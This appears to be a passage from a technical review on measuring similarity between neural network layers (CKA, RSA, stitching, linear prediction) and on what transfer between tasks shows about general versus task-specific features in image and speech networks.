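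If A and B have different tasks, the joined network performs B's task, so the researcher must test it on B's inputs and labels. Stitching B's early part to A's later part is a separate test and may give a different result. The layer-handover test on the speaker networks was more lenient than stitching, because the layers above the donated ones were trained from scratch. Passing it shows that early layers are useful to a new network, but those layers may not match any layer of an existing one.

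### Which matches imply which

A perfect unit match implies a perfect linear match, since reordering and rescaling units are linear. It implies a perfect geometric match only if every unit is rescaled by the same factor, as the shrunken layer shows.

If CKA is 1, the two tables differ only by a rotation or reflection, a common scale and a constant shift. A linear map can reproduce all of these, so the linear match is perfect in both directions. The unit match may still be poor, as it is for the rotated layer. A perfect RSA score can mean less, because with a rank correlation it requires only that the distances come in the same order.

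If A predicts B's layer perfectly, A can also feed the rest of B without loss, because the fitted map can serve as the connecting layer. The converse doesn't hold, because if the later part of B doesn't use one of that layer's units, stitching can succeed even when A has no information about that unit.

These rules can fail when scores are high but not perfect. In the last example, CKA was 0.9999 although one unit in each layer had no counterpart. If the later part of B multiplies the weak unit in B's layer by a large weight, stitching could fail badly.

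The rules also show how much we can learn from a failed match. If no linear connecting layer can make stitching work, there is no perfect match of the other three kinds from A to B. A poor stitching result doesn't prove that no such layer exists, since training can miss one that would have worked. A failed unit match rules out much less, because the same features may be spread differently across the units.

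### Scores that arise by chance

With enough weights, a fitted map can predict anything on the inputs used to fit it. If two layers are unrelated, the expected R² on those inputs is about p/(n − 1), where p is the number of predicting units and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 recordings, the expected R² is 0.13 for 128 units, 0.51 for 512 units and 1 for 999 units. On new recordings, the same maps would score about zero or below.

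Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any measure, such as CCA, that is unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same score to all layers with at least as many units as inputs, provided that the responses to different inputs are linearly independent. Wu and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their comparison of brain recordings because the recordings had so many measurement points relative to the number of images that the scores were inflated.

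The remedy is to score the map on held-out inputs. Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into five parts, fit the map on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. They do the same for Procrustes and soft matching, because choosing a rotation or a pairing is also a kind of fitting. With 100 inputs, the best of 128 unrelated candidates will correlate with a given unit at about 0.26 by chance. For sound, all the time steps from one recording should stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring steps are so alike that the held-out inputs would otherwise nearly duplicate inputs used for fitting.

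Chance also inflates CKA, even though CKA involves no fitting. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that ordinary CKA scores tables of random numbers as similar when units far outnumber inputs. This happens because the calculation includes each input's similarity to itself, which is high in both networks whatever they compute. For two unrelated tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows (inputs) and p columns (units), CKA is about p/(n + p).

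This could distort a comparison of early and later layers. If each row is a one-second recording, the first layer of the wav2vec 2.0 front end has about 1.6 million columns and the last has 25,088. For 10,000 recordings, the formula gives a chance score of 0.99 for the first layer and about 0.7 for the last, so early layers would seem to match better even if nothing matched. Real activations are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller. It is also unlikely to explain all of the early-layer match that Kornblith and colleagues found, because scores were much lower when they compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design.

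Researchers now correct for the inflation and check the correction. Debiased CKA removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses a corrected estimate with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. As a check, the researchers shuffled the inputs in one table so that its rows no longer matched the other's, and the score fell to 0.00054 or less. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling to correct any measure, by comparing the real score with the scores from shuffled tables. For CKA, the result agrees closely with the debiased version.

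Recording only some of a layer's units causes the opposite error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that CKA is too low on average if it is corrected only for the number of inputs. The shortfall depends on the layer's intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which its responses vary. By the paper's approximation, two perfectly aligned layers with a dimensionality of 101 would score only 0.5 if the researcher sampled 100 units from each. This mainly affects brain recordings, since anyone with access to an artificial network can record every unit.

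Width can also make networks genuinely more alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks rises towards 1 as their layers get wider, and that early layers approach 1 first. Inflation might explain some of that rise, but Csiszárik and colleagues found that wider versions of ResNet-20 also stitch together better, and this inflation doesn't affect the accuracy of a joined network.

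### Disagreements on real networks

Even for networks trained on the same task, the measures can give opposite answers. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compared image networks that differed only in their initial weights. It looked for the largest groups of units, one in each network, where every unit in either group could be reproduced, within a set error, by a weighted sum of units in the other. The score, the share of all units that belonged to these groups, was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks, though often higher near the input and the output.

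A year later, Kornblith and colleagues reported CKA results that suggested the opposite. For each layer of their ten CIFAR-10 networks, they looked for the most similar layer in another of the ten. A good measure should usually pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and the versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. The regression formula scores the fit on the same inputs used to make it, which may have lowered its accuracy. The gap also depends on the network's design. In Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did better than chance.

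These results are compatible if the networks share a few strong directions and differ in many weak ones, like the layers with the replaced weak unit. Kornblith and colleagues found evidence of this in a late layer with 64 units, where two networks shared only about 10 directions, the same as the number of classes. CKA depends mainly on those strong directions, whereas Wang and colleagues' measure requires each unit to be reproduced accurately.

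More recently, Wu and colleagues compared many measures on the same 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet photographs. They grouped the models into families by design and training method. For each measure, they calculated how much more similar models were within a family than between families, and divided this by the typical spread of the scores.

| Measure | Separation between families |
|---|---|
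| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Measures that fit a map separate the families less well when the map has more freedom. This may be because different families contain much of the same information but arrange it differently. Wu and colleagues leave open whether that is right or whether the flexible measures are just less sensitive. A measure that separates the families well may not be right for every purpose, since it could be picking up quirks of design that have little to do with the task.

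The geometric measures don't always agree with one another either. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA, CKA and Procrustes to rank 27 representations of speech by how well they reflect the acoustic differences between vowels. The three rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. When they excluded the untrained networks and other controls, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

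### What failed to match in the later layers

The claim that the later layers do not match is incomplete unless we know which kind of match failed. In Kornblith and colleagues' image networks, it was the geometric match, which can fail just because one network stretches some directions more than another does. For example, a network that identifies speakers might respond strongly to differences between voices, while one that transcribes words keeps the same information but responds to it weakly. CKA between them would be low even if a linear map could recover all the information.

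Of the four meanings, the filter pairing in the speaker networks is closest to a unit match, because it links single filters. It isn't a unit match, though, because it compares the filters' preferred sounds rather than their responses to the same recordings.

Even a true unit match would miss features that the two networks spread over their filters differently. If each fourth-layer filter in the VoxCeleb network were a mixture of several LibriSpeech filters, few would match any single LibriSpeech filter, although a linear map might still recover one layer from the other. We therefore can't tell from the failed pairing in layers 4 and 5 whether the two networks learned different features or divided the same features differently among their filters. Playing the same recordings to both networks and measuring the linear match on held-out recordings would help decide between these explanations.

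## General and task-dependent features: what transfer between tasks measures

Afonja and colleagues call the later features of their speaker networks "task dependent". This could mean that a network trained on other voices doesn't learn those features, or that it would have no use for them. Matching filters between networks can test only the first claim. To test the second, researchers use one network's features on another task and measure how well the features work there.

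In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) made this test precise by defining the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which they can be used for another task B. By this definition, a layer is general only with respect to a particular second task.

### Freezing the early layers and retraining the rest

The method has four steps:

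1. Train one network on task A and another of the same design on task B.
2. Copy the first n layers of network A into a new network and freeze them, so that training can't change their weights.
3. Give the layers above random initial weights and train them on task B.
4. Compare the new network's accuracy on task B with that of the network trained on B from the start.

If the two accuracies are equal, the first n layers of network A are general with respect to B. If the new network does worse, those layers may be specific to A. Repeating the test for every n shows the layer at which accuracy starts to fall.

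Yosinski and colleagues used an eight-layer image network, close to the design that won the ImageNet classification competition in 2012. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, with about 645,000 photographs in each group, and repeated the experiment for four different splits. A network trained on one group classified 62.5% of its test photographs correctly.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from one half to the other. Freezing layer 3 as well lowered accuracy slightly, and freezing layers 4 to 7 lowered it more. With all seven layers frozen, accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the original network's.

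Classifying one random half of ImageNet is very similar to classifying the other, because both contain several kinds of cat, dog and so on. For a harder test, the researchers put 551 classes of mostly man-made things in one group and 449 classes of mostly natural things in the other. The drop in accuracy with seven frozen layers rose to 25 points.

These layers were still much better than untrained ones. When the researchers froze layers with random weights instead, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to guessing from the third onwards. Training failed to converge in at least one of these cases, so better settings might have helped. The later layers of the network trained on man-made things were therefore partly specific to those things, but much of what they had learned was still useful for classifying plants and animals.

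### Accuracy lost by cutting a network in two

Freezing layers can also reduce accuracy even when the task stays the same. Yosinski and colleagues found this in a control experiment. They took a network trained on task B, froze its first n layers, gave the layers above new random weights and trained the network on task B again.

With one or two frozen layers, the retrained network did as well as the original. With three to six, it did worse, especially with four or five. With seven, it was almost as accurate as the original.

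The frozen layers must have provided everything task B needs, since the original upper layers had reached full accuracy with them. Retraining failed to find upper layers that were equally good. The researchers attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, in which units in neighbouring layers develop together and come to depend on one another's details.

A fourth-layer unit might respond to both fur and grass, while a fifth-layer unit uses another fourth-layer unit to subtract the response to grass. If both layers are learning, a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. But if the fourth layer is frozen and the fifth starts from random weights, only the fifth layer and those above it can adjust. The performance loss shrinks near the output, probably because few layers remain to relearn.

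The control allows us to divide the loss into two parts:

acc(B) − acc(AnB) = [ acc(B) − acc(BnB) ] + [ acc(BnB) − acc(AnB) ]

Here acc(B) is the accuracy of the original network, acc(BnB) is that of the control with n frozen layers, and acc(AnB) is that of the network with n frozen layers from task A. The first bracket is the drop in accuracy from cutting the network, and the second is the further drop from using features learned on task A instead of task B.

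Suppose the original network scores 62%, the control 56% and the transfer network 54%. The transfer network has lost 8 points, 6 from the cut and 2 from the change of task. Yosinski and colleagues found that the cut caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while the change of task caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the middle layers would have looked much more task-dependent than they were. This division assumes that a cut lowers accuracy by the same amount whichever task the frozen layers come from, which may be only roughly true.

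Both kinds of loss disappeared when the copied layers could also be trained. Retraining on the same task gave the original accuracy, while moving from task A to task B gave slightly better accuracy than training on B alone, by 1.6 points on average. Longer training doesn't explain this gain, because the same-task networks were trained for just as long and didn't show it. Some benefit of training on task A's photographs lasted through 450,000 further training steps on task B.

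So an experiment that lets copied layers change can miss task dependence completely. The layer-handover test on the speaker networks may have this weakness.

### Speech, emotion and language

In *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) tested two tasks that depend on different aspects of speech. One was recognising phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, and the other was recognising whether a speaker was angry, happy, sad or neutral. The phoneme network trained on 462 speakers from the TIMIT dataset, and the emotion data were 5,531 utterances from the IEMOCAP dataset.

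Fayek and colleagues used two network designs, one with two convolutional and four fully connected layers, and the other with ten convolutional and three fully connected layers. In both, transfer worsened gradually from the early layers to the late ones. The pattern was similar for the two designs apart from a few outliers, so they conclude that the relationship between the tasks matters more than the architecture. They present these results only as a graph.

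They don't report a same-task control, but their procedure should make the cut less harmful. They copied every layer except the output layer, and the unfrozen layers started retraining from their copied weights instead of random ones, so neighbouring layers still fitted each other at that point. This makes task dependence a more likely explanation for the decline, although upper layers trained on phonemes may also be a poor starting point for learning emotions.

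The layer numbers in this experiment aren't comparable with those in the speaker networks. Fayek and colleagues fed their networks the energy in 40 frequency bands, which a fixed calculation had extracted from the raw sound. A network that takes raw sound has to learn this step in its first layer.

Changing the language is a smaller change of task. *How Transferable Are Features In Convolutional Neural Network Acoustic Models Across Languages?* (2019) adapted the frozen-layer method to English, Dutch and German acoustic models, the parts of speech recognisers that identify speech sounds. The first two layers transferred completely between languages. Layers up to the eighth also transferred very well, though they showed some signs of being language-specific. The fully connected layers above them were more language-specific, but further training could adapt them to the new language.

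The last of these changes happens where the network switches from convolutional to fully connected layers, so the type of layer may contribute to the drop, along with depth. The three languages are closely related, so layers that transfer well among them might transfer less well to Mandarin.

### Transfer depends on the direction and on the second task

Layers from task A may work well for task B even if layers from B work badly for A. Fayek and colleagues found this in 40-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Layers trained on either CIFAR collection transferred better than layers trained on house numbers. The researchers suggest this is because the CIFAR classes are more general than the ten digits. More training data can't be the reason, since the house-number network had nearly 600,000 training images and each CIFAR network had 45,000.

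They don't report a similar asymmetry between phonemes and emotions. However, the image result may help explain why the choice of donor mattered so little in Afonja and colleagues' image experiment. Their target network classified house numbers, so the CIFAR-100 layers were transferred in the easier direction. If the target had classified CIFAR-100 objects instead, layers trained on house numbers might have helped much less.

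The choice of second task matters as much as the direction. In *Composing General Audio Representation by Fusing Multilayer Features of a Pre-trained Model*, Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2022) tested three networks trained on large labelled collections of YouTube audio. Without changing the networks, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's output for each of nine other tasks.

This version of the test is stricter because a single linear layer replaces everything above the frozen layers. A layer does well only if weighted sums of its features are enough to perform the task. Early layers can fail even if they contain all the information the task needs, because a linear classifier can't do the remaining processing.

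The late layers did best for the two tasks with environmental sounds and for music genres. The middle layers did best for spoken commands, speakers, languages, emotions, musical instruments and pitch. The next table compares the usual final output of CNN14, a convolutional network with six blocks of layers, with a combination of its third and sixth blocks.

| Second task | Final output | Blocks 3 and 6 |
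|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| Music genre | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Spoken commands | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Speaker identification (VoxCeleb) | 8.0% | 50.6% |
| Pitch | 10.4% | 32.4% |

The combination gives the classifier more numbers and preserves more detail about frequency, so the middle block isn't responsible for all of the improvement. But when Niizumi and colleagues computed features from every block in the same way, performance on the speech tasks still peaked in the middle.

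CNN14's final output is therefore highly general when the second task is recognising environmental sounds, but barely general when it is identifying speakers. We learn very little from calling that layer "task-dependent" unless we also name the second task.

### Sharing layers between speech and music

Another way to find general layers is to train one network on two tasks at once and see how many layers the tasks can share. Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, did this with speech and music. Their best-performing network had shared early layers followed by separate pathways for speech and music. It did both tasks as well as human listeners, with a similar pattern of errors. King, Teki and Willmore (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex*, note that brain scans also suggest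 separate processing of speech and music beyond the primary auditory cortex.

The shared layers learned from both tasks, so this experiment tests whether any one set of early features can work for both speech and music. The frozen-layer method tests whether features learned for speech alone also work for music. They might not, even if features learned from both tasks work for both.

The point at which the best network branches may also depend on the width of its layers, not only on the two tasks. Two tasks that share a late layer have to divide its units between them, and a wider layer might have room for both sets of features. Kell and colleagues found that separate late layers worked better in the networks they tried, but this doesn't show that speech and music can't share late layers.

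### Speech recognisers whose later layers transfer well

In some experiments, nearly the whole network transfers. In *Effects of Layer Freezing on Transferring a Speech Recognition System*, Eberhard and Zesch (2021) adapted DeepSpeech, an English speech recogniser, to German and Swiss German. It has six layers, of which the fourth is an LSTM, a layer that carries information forward in time, and the last gives a score for each letter. The researchers copied the first five layers, gave the last one new random weights because the alphabets differ, and froze different numbers of layers during retraining. The table shows the share of words the recogniser got wrong.

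| Training | German | Swiss German |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, nothing copied | 70% | 74% |
| Copied, none frozen | 63% | 76% |
| Layer 1 frozen | 48% | 69% |
| Layers 1–2 frozen | 44% | 67% |
| Layers 1–3 frozen | 44% | 68% |
| Layers 1–4 frozen | 45% | 68% |
| Layers 1–5 frozen | 44% | 70% |

With five layers frozen, only the output layer could learn about German, yet the error rate was the same as with two layers frozen. Eberhard and Zesch conclude that the LSTM was less specific to English than they had expected.

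These results are consistent with the losses on ImageNet because they come from a different comparison. The English recogniser was trained on more than 6,500 hours of speech, but the researchers had only 315 hours of German and 70 of Swiss German. The table shows that English layers are better than the ones a network can learn from that much German. A recogniser trained on 6,500 hours of German might do far better, and freezing English layers in it might then make it worse. Yosinski and colleagues made the same point about earlier successes with images, which showed only that copied layers beat training from scratch on the new task.

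Freezing layers also helps when the dataset is small, because a network with fewer trainable weights has less scope to overfit, or learn accidental details of the training examples. On German, the copied network with no frozen layers did much worse than the one with a single frozen layer, so retraining seems to have damaged the layers it could change. In the ImageNet experiments, where data were plentiful, networks did better when the copied layers could learn. Eberhard and Zesch likewise expect freezing to help less with more data.

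English and German also have many sounds and letters in common. *Transfer Learning for Speech Recognition on a Budget* (2017), which adapted another English recogniser to German, describes its lower layers as learning the sounds of speech and its higher layers as mapping those sounds to spelling. If so, adapting to a language with familiar sounds but a new spelling system would mainly require changes in the higher layers, while unfamiliar sounds would also require changes in the lower ones. The paper predicts serious difficulty in moving from English to Mandarin, but suggests that copied weights would still be a better start than random ones, because all languages share very basic audio features.

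### Audio networks trained without labels

In *Self-Supervised Convolutional Audio Models are Flexible Acoustic Feature Learners*, Ogg (2025) found good transfer between kinds of sound that differ much more. He used self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the recordings instead of from labels. His method, BYOL-A, alters each recording, for example by adding noise or stretching it, and trains the network to give the same output despite the changes.

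Ogg trained three networks with the same design, one on about 5,000 hours of speech, one on about 5,000 hours of other sounds, and one on both. He then trained a linear layer on each network's frozen output for several tasks, including recognising environmental sounds, musical instruments, spoken commands and speakers. All three networks did well on most tasks, and training on the kind of sound used in a task gave only a small advantage.

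The networks' outputs were also similar. Ogg used RSA to compare how the networks arranged the same recordings. The speech and non-speech networks correlated at 0.88, and each correlated at 0.95 with the network trained on both.

Ogg also tested two well-known networks of other designs. Yamnet had learned to recognise sounds from labelled YouTube audio, and WavLM had learned from English speech without labels. Each excelled on the kind of sound it was trained on and tended to do poorly on others. Their correlations with the three BYOL-A networks were between 0.34 and 0.42.

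WavLM trained without labels and its later layers still specialised, so the lack of labels alone does not explain why BYOL-A's did not. A better explanation may be that BYOL-A uses the same objective for speech and for other sounds. The network's small size may matter too. It has only two convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers, and distances between its outputs were related to simple properties such as pitch and loudness in certain frequency bands. Its last layer might therefore compute features that a deeper network computes in its early layers.

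Ogg trained one network on each collection. Training a second speech network from different initial weights would show how close to 1 the correlation can get when the data are the same. If the two speech networks also had a correlation of about 0.88, changing from speech to other sounds would have made no measurable difference to the output.

### Traces of a first language

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, studied what remains of one task after a network switches to another. They modelled their experiment on people adopted abroad as children, who forget their first language but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. They trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched abruptly to another, with every layer free to change. They used English, French and German, with about 1,000 hours of speech for each.

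A speech recogniser trained on German and then switched to French soon lost its ability to recognise German. After 4,000 training steps on French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word was 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers replaced the sound with scrambled input. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

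The researchers then compared the layers of these networks using RSA on 500 German recordings. They had two reference levels: the similarity between networks trained on the same language from different initial weights, and the similarity between networks trained on different languages. To compare layers, they measured the trace of the first language as

trace = ( s − c ) / ( 1 − c )

where s is the similarity between the switched network and a network trained only on the first language, and c is the cross-language level. For example, if c is 0.80 and s is 0.816, the trace is 0.016/0.20, or 8%. In the first four of the recogniser's 12 encoder layers (the layers that process the sound), the trace was between 4% and 8%. In the other eight it was close to zero.

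The trace helped the switched network relearn German. When the researchers trained it on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than one that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from German in particular. They then exchanged groups of layers between the switched network and the French-only one. The advantage was smallest after they exchanged the first four layers. Plantinga and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in their results they describe it only as the smallest gap.

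A layer can keep a trace of an old task because it already works well for the new one, so training changes it little. Early layers can therefore be general and still retain something specific to German. The later layers lost their trace because training on French rewrote them. The researchers suggest that early layers also change little because altering them would disrupt all the layers above, which resembles the co-adaptation in the ImageNet networks.

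The experiment also shows that early layers can be general without being identical across languages. For some language pairs, the early layers were almost as similar across languages as within the same language, but earlier training on German still made a small difference there. A frozen-layer test can easily miss such a difference, because the layers above can adapt to it without any measurable loss of accuracy.

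### Transfer without a match, and a match without transfer

A second task can benefit from features that training on it alone would never produce. Suppose that a layer of network A has 100 independent units, each with variance 1, and that task B needs only one of them. Network B, trained on task B, learns just that one unit. If we freeze A's layer and train a new output for task B, the result can perform as well as network B, because the new output can ignore the other 99 units.

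The two layers nevertheless match very poorly. For n inputs, ‖XᵀY‖² is n², ‖XᵀX‖ is 10n and ‖YᵀY‖ is n, so CKA is n²/(10n²) = 0.1. Network A's layer predicts B's unit perfectly, but B's unit explains only 1% of the variance in A's layer. Transfer from B to A would fail if task A needed the other units in A's layer.

All the networks that Ogg tested were good at detecting whether a recording contained speech, including Yamnet and WavLM, even though the correlation between those two was only 0.34. So two layers that arrange sounds very differently can both be useful for the same task.

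Accuracy can also fall after transfer when the features are identical. In the same-task control of Yosinski and colleagues, the frozen layers were exact copies of layers from a network that already did task B well, yet accuracy fell when the network was cut in the middle. A loss of accuracy after transfer is therefore not enough to show that two networks learned different features.

The missing pairs in layers 4 and 5 of the two speaker networks don't show whether VoxCeleb's later features would help identify LibriSpeech's readers. One could test this by freezing the first four layers of the VoxCeleb network, training new upper layers on LibriSpeech's speaker labels, and doing the same with the first four layers of a LibriSpeech network. If both performed equally well, the VoxCeleb features would be general with respect to LibriSpeech, even though few of the VoxCeleb network's filters had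 a match in the LibriSpeech network.

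## Separating the effect of the task from the random start and the architecture

Two networks can end up with different later layers even if they train on the same task. If the fourth-layer filters of two LibriSpeech networks paired up as badly as those of the LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb networks did, we could conclude very little about the effect of the task from the bad pairing between LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb.

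Most of the evidence on pairs of networks trained on the same task comes from image networks. Architecture also contributes to the similarity between two networks, because networks with the same architecture process their inputs in similar ways even before training.

### Same-task networks become less alike with depth

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They looked for matches between the units of image networks, first pairing units one-to-one and also allowing several units to share a partner. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which reused the method on other networks, the image networks reliably learned shallow features that detect edges, but sometimes differed in features closer to the meaning of the image.

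In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues measured the change layer by layer. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 and varied only the random initial weights. The networks had almost the same accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%.

For each layer, the researchers used RSA on 1,000 test images and squared the correlation to get the share of variance that two networks' distances have in common. They averaged this share over all 45 pairs of the ten networks.

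The first layers were highly similar, and the similarity fell gradually with depth. Two other designs showed the same decline. The right-hand column gives the approximate correlation before squaring, which is how most RSA studies report their scores.

| Network | Training images | Lowest shared variance in any layer | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | CIFAR-10 | 44% | 0.66 |
| All-CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 71% | 0.84 |
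| AlexNet | ImageNet | 62% | 0.79 |

*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that AlexNet's similarity is still above 95% in the third layer, falls to a low of 62% in the first fully connected layer, and recovers to 84% in the layer just before the output. The recovery may reflect the labels, which were the same for all ten networks. Wang and colleagues, using a much stricter measure, also found that matches were often better near the input and the output than in between.

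Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on two separate sets of images from the same categories. Similarity fell about as much as it did when they changed only the initial weights. So researchers who compare networks trained on different images could easily mistake an effect of the random start for an effect of the data, unless they also compare networks that differ only in their initial weights.

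### Where the same-task differences lie

To classify images, a network has to separate the categories, but it can arrange the images within each one in many ways. Mehrer and colleagues tested whether this freedom explains the differences between networks. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, they averaged the responses to the 100 images of each category and compared the distances between the ten averages across networks. The networks shared 88% of the variance in these distances, compared with 44% for the distances between individual images.

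Averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers averaged random groups of images instead of categories, the shared variance was significantly lower, with a 95% interval of 14% to 81%. The ten networks therefore arrange the categories in much the same way but differ in where they place each image within its category.

The layers that separated the categories best were also the least alike across networks, with a correlation of −0.92. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because All-CNN-C has only nine convolutional layers and both quantities change steadily with depth. Anything else that changes steadily with depth would correlate with them too.

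The same-task difference also depends on the distance measure. The 88% and 44% figures use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns. With straight-line distance, they rise to 95% and 74%. Researchers therefore can't simply apply a baseline from one study to another.

### Two ways to solve exclusive-or

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) gives a small example of two networks that solve the same task with very different hidden layers. Like the tiny networks of Theiss and colleagues, both have two hidden units and solve exclusive-or (XOR), giving 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

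Network 1 has an AND unit, which responds when both inputs are 1, and an OR unit, which responds when at least one is. Subtracting AND from OR gives the right output. Network 2 has one unit that responds only to (1, 0) and another that responds only to (0, 1), and it adds their outputs.

| Input | Network 1 (AND, OR) | Network 2 (first only, second only) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
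| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Four inputs make six pairs. The next table gives the straight-line distance between the hidden responses to each pair.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in network 1 | Distance in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

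The inputs that are furthest apart in one network are in the same place in the other. The correlation between the two lists of distances is −0.79, so these networks would get a lower RSA score than two unrelated ones. Linear CKA, which can't be negative, is 0.2.

The hidden layers also contain different information. Network 1's hidden layer responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it can't be used to tell which input was 1. Network 2's hidden layer responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear match therefore fails in both directions, even though the networks give the same output for every input.

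Real networks trained on the same task usually have positive correlations, even though such networks can differ as much as those in the example. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that this is because a large hidden layer probably contains some units from each solution, although the network still favours one. This would make large networks more alike than those in the example, but less alike than networks trained on a task with only one natural solution.

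Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained five-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Some networks could predict the label from an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. Others had to rely on an XOR feature because the easy feature did not predict the label. Networks that used the easy feature were much more similar to one another than networks that had to use XOR were.

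So we can't assume that every task has the same baseline. Theory doesn't give us a baseline either, although *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states conditions, including that the task is hard enough, under which a linear match in two neighbouring layers implies a unit match.

### Same-task, cross-task and untrained pairs

Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks trained on different tasks. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with the three features varying independently. Some networks learned to name the shape, others the texture and others the colour, so the tasks used the same kind of image but different labels.

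The researchers used two architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and compared their upper layers using RSA. The table gives the scores they report for pairs of networks trained on the same task and for untrained pairs.

| Pair | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two shape networks | 0.624 | 0.615–0.632 |
| Two texture networks | 0.408 | 0.394–0.420 |
| Two untrained networks | 0.619 | 0.542–0.702 |

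Networks trained on different tasks were much less alike than networks trained on the same task. They were even less alike than a trained network and an untrained one. For example, a shape network was more similar to an untrained network than to a texture network.

Hermann and Lampinen trained a linear classifier on each layer to see how easily it could identify shape, texture and colour. Even in untrained networks, the classifiers did better than guessing on all three. Training the network made the target feature easier to identify and the others harder, although the classifiers still did better than guessing on those.

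Suppose an untrained layer has one unit for shape and one for texture, each with variance 1. Training on shape cuts the variance of the texture unit to 0.1, and training on texture does the same to the shape unit. CKA between the untrained layer and either trained layer is 1.1/(1.414 × 1.005), or 0.77. Between the two trained layers, it is 0.2/1.01, or 0.20, because each task moved the layer in a different direction.

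The score for texture networks is also well below the score for untrained ones, so training on texture made these networks less similar. Mehrer and colleagues also found that their networks became less similar as they became more accurate during training. *Agent Embeddings* reports the opposite for small networks that learned to balance a pole. The skilled ones had more similar representations than the poor ones, even though they chose different actions. Whether training makes networks more or less similar seems to depend on the task.

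A high similarity score can also be misleading. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to report both the easy feature and the XOR feature. The hidden layers of these networks closely resembled those of networks that used only the easy feature. Two networks with different tasks could therefore get a high score because they share one easy feature, even if everything else they compute is different.

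### Cross-task similarity, layer by layer

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100 and found that early layers matched across the datasets but later layers didn't. They used test images from both datasets, so the result doesn't depend on using only the kind of images one group was trained on. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group.

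This is compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that trained networks are closer to untrained ones than to networks trained on another task. Two tasks can make networks more similar in the layers where both tasks need the same features, and less similar elsewhere. Recognising 10 kinds of object and recognising 100 kinds require many of the same early features. Hermann and Lampinen measured only upper layers, and the shape and texture tasks were designed so that the feature needed for one is useless for the other.

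CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in both images and labels, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two makes the later layers differ. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, kept the images the same. They used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million pictures of objects in random positions against random backgrounds. They then trained copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to estimate different things about these pictures: how far away the object was, where it was in the picture, how it was rotated, or what it was.

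The researchers used CKA to compare the networks' responses to 2,000 new pictures after the 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th layers. For each target, they also trained several networks from different initial weights, which gave them a baseline at every layer for how similar networks trained on the same task are.

Through the 11th layer, networks with different targets were often at least as similar as networks with the same target and different initial weights. In a plot that placed similar networks close together, those with different targets stayed mixed until the last few layers. By the 15th layer they had separated by target, with the rotation networks furthest from the rest.

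This is strong evidence that changing the target alone can make later layers differ by more than the random start does. It also shows that the target can have little effect through more than half of a network, even when one task (estimating distance) takes a single output number and the other (naming the object) takes 117.

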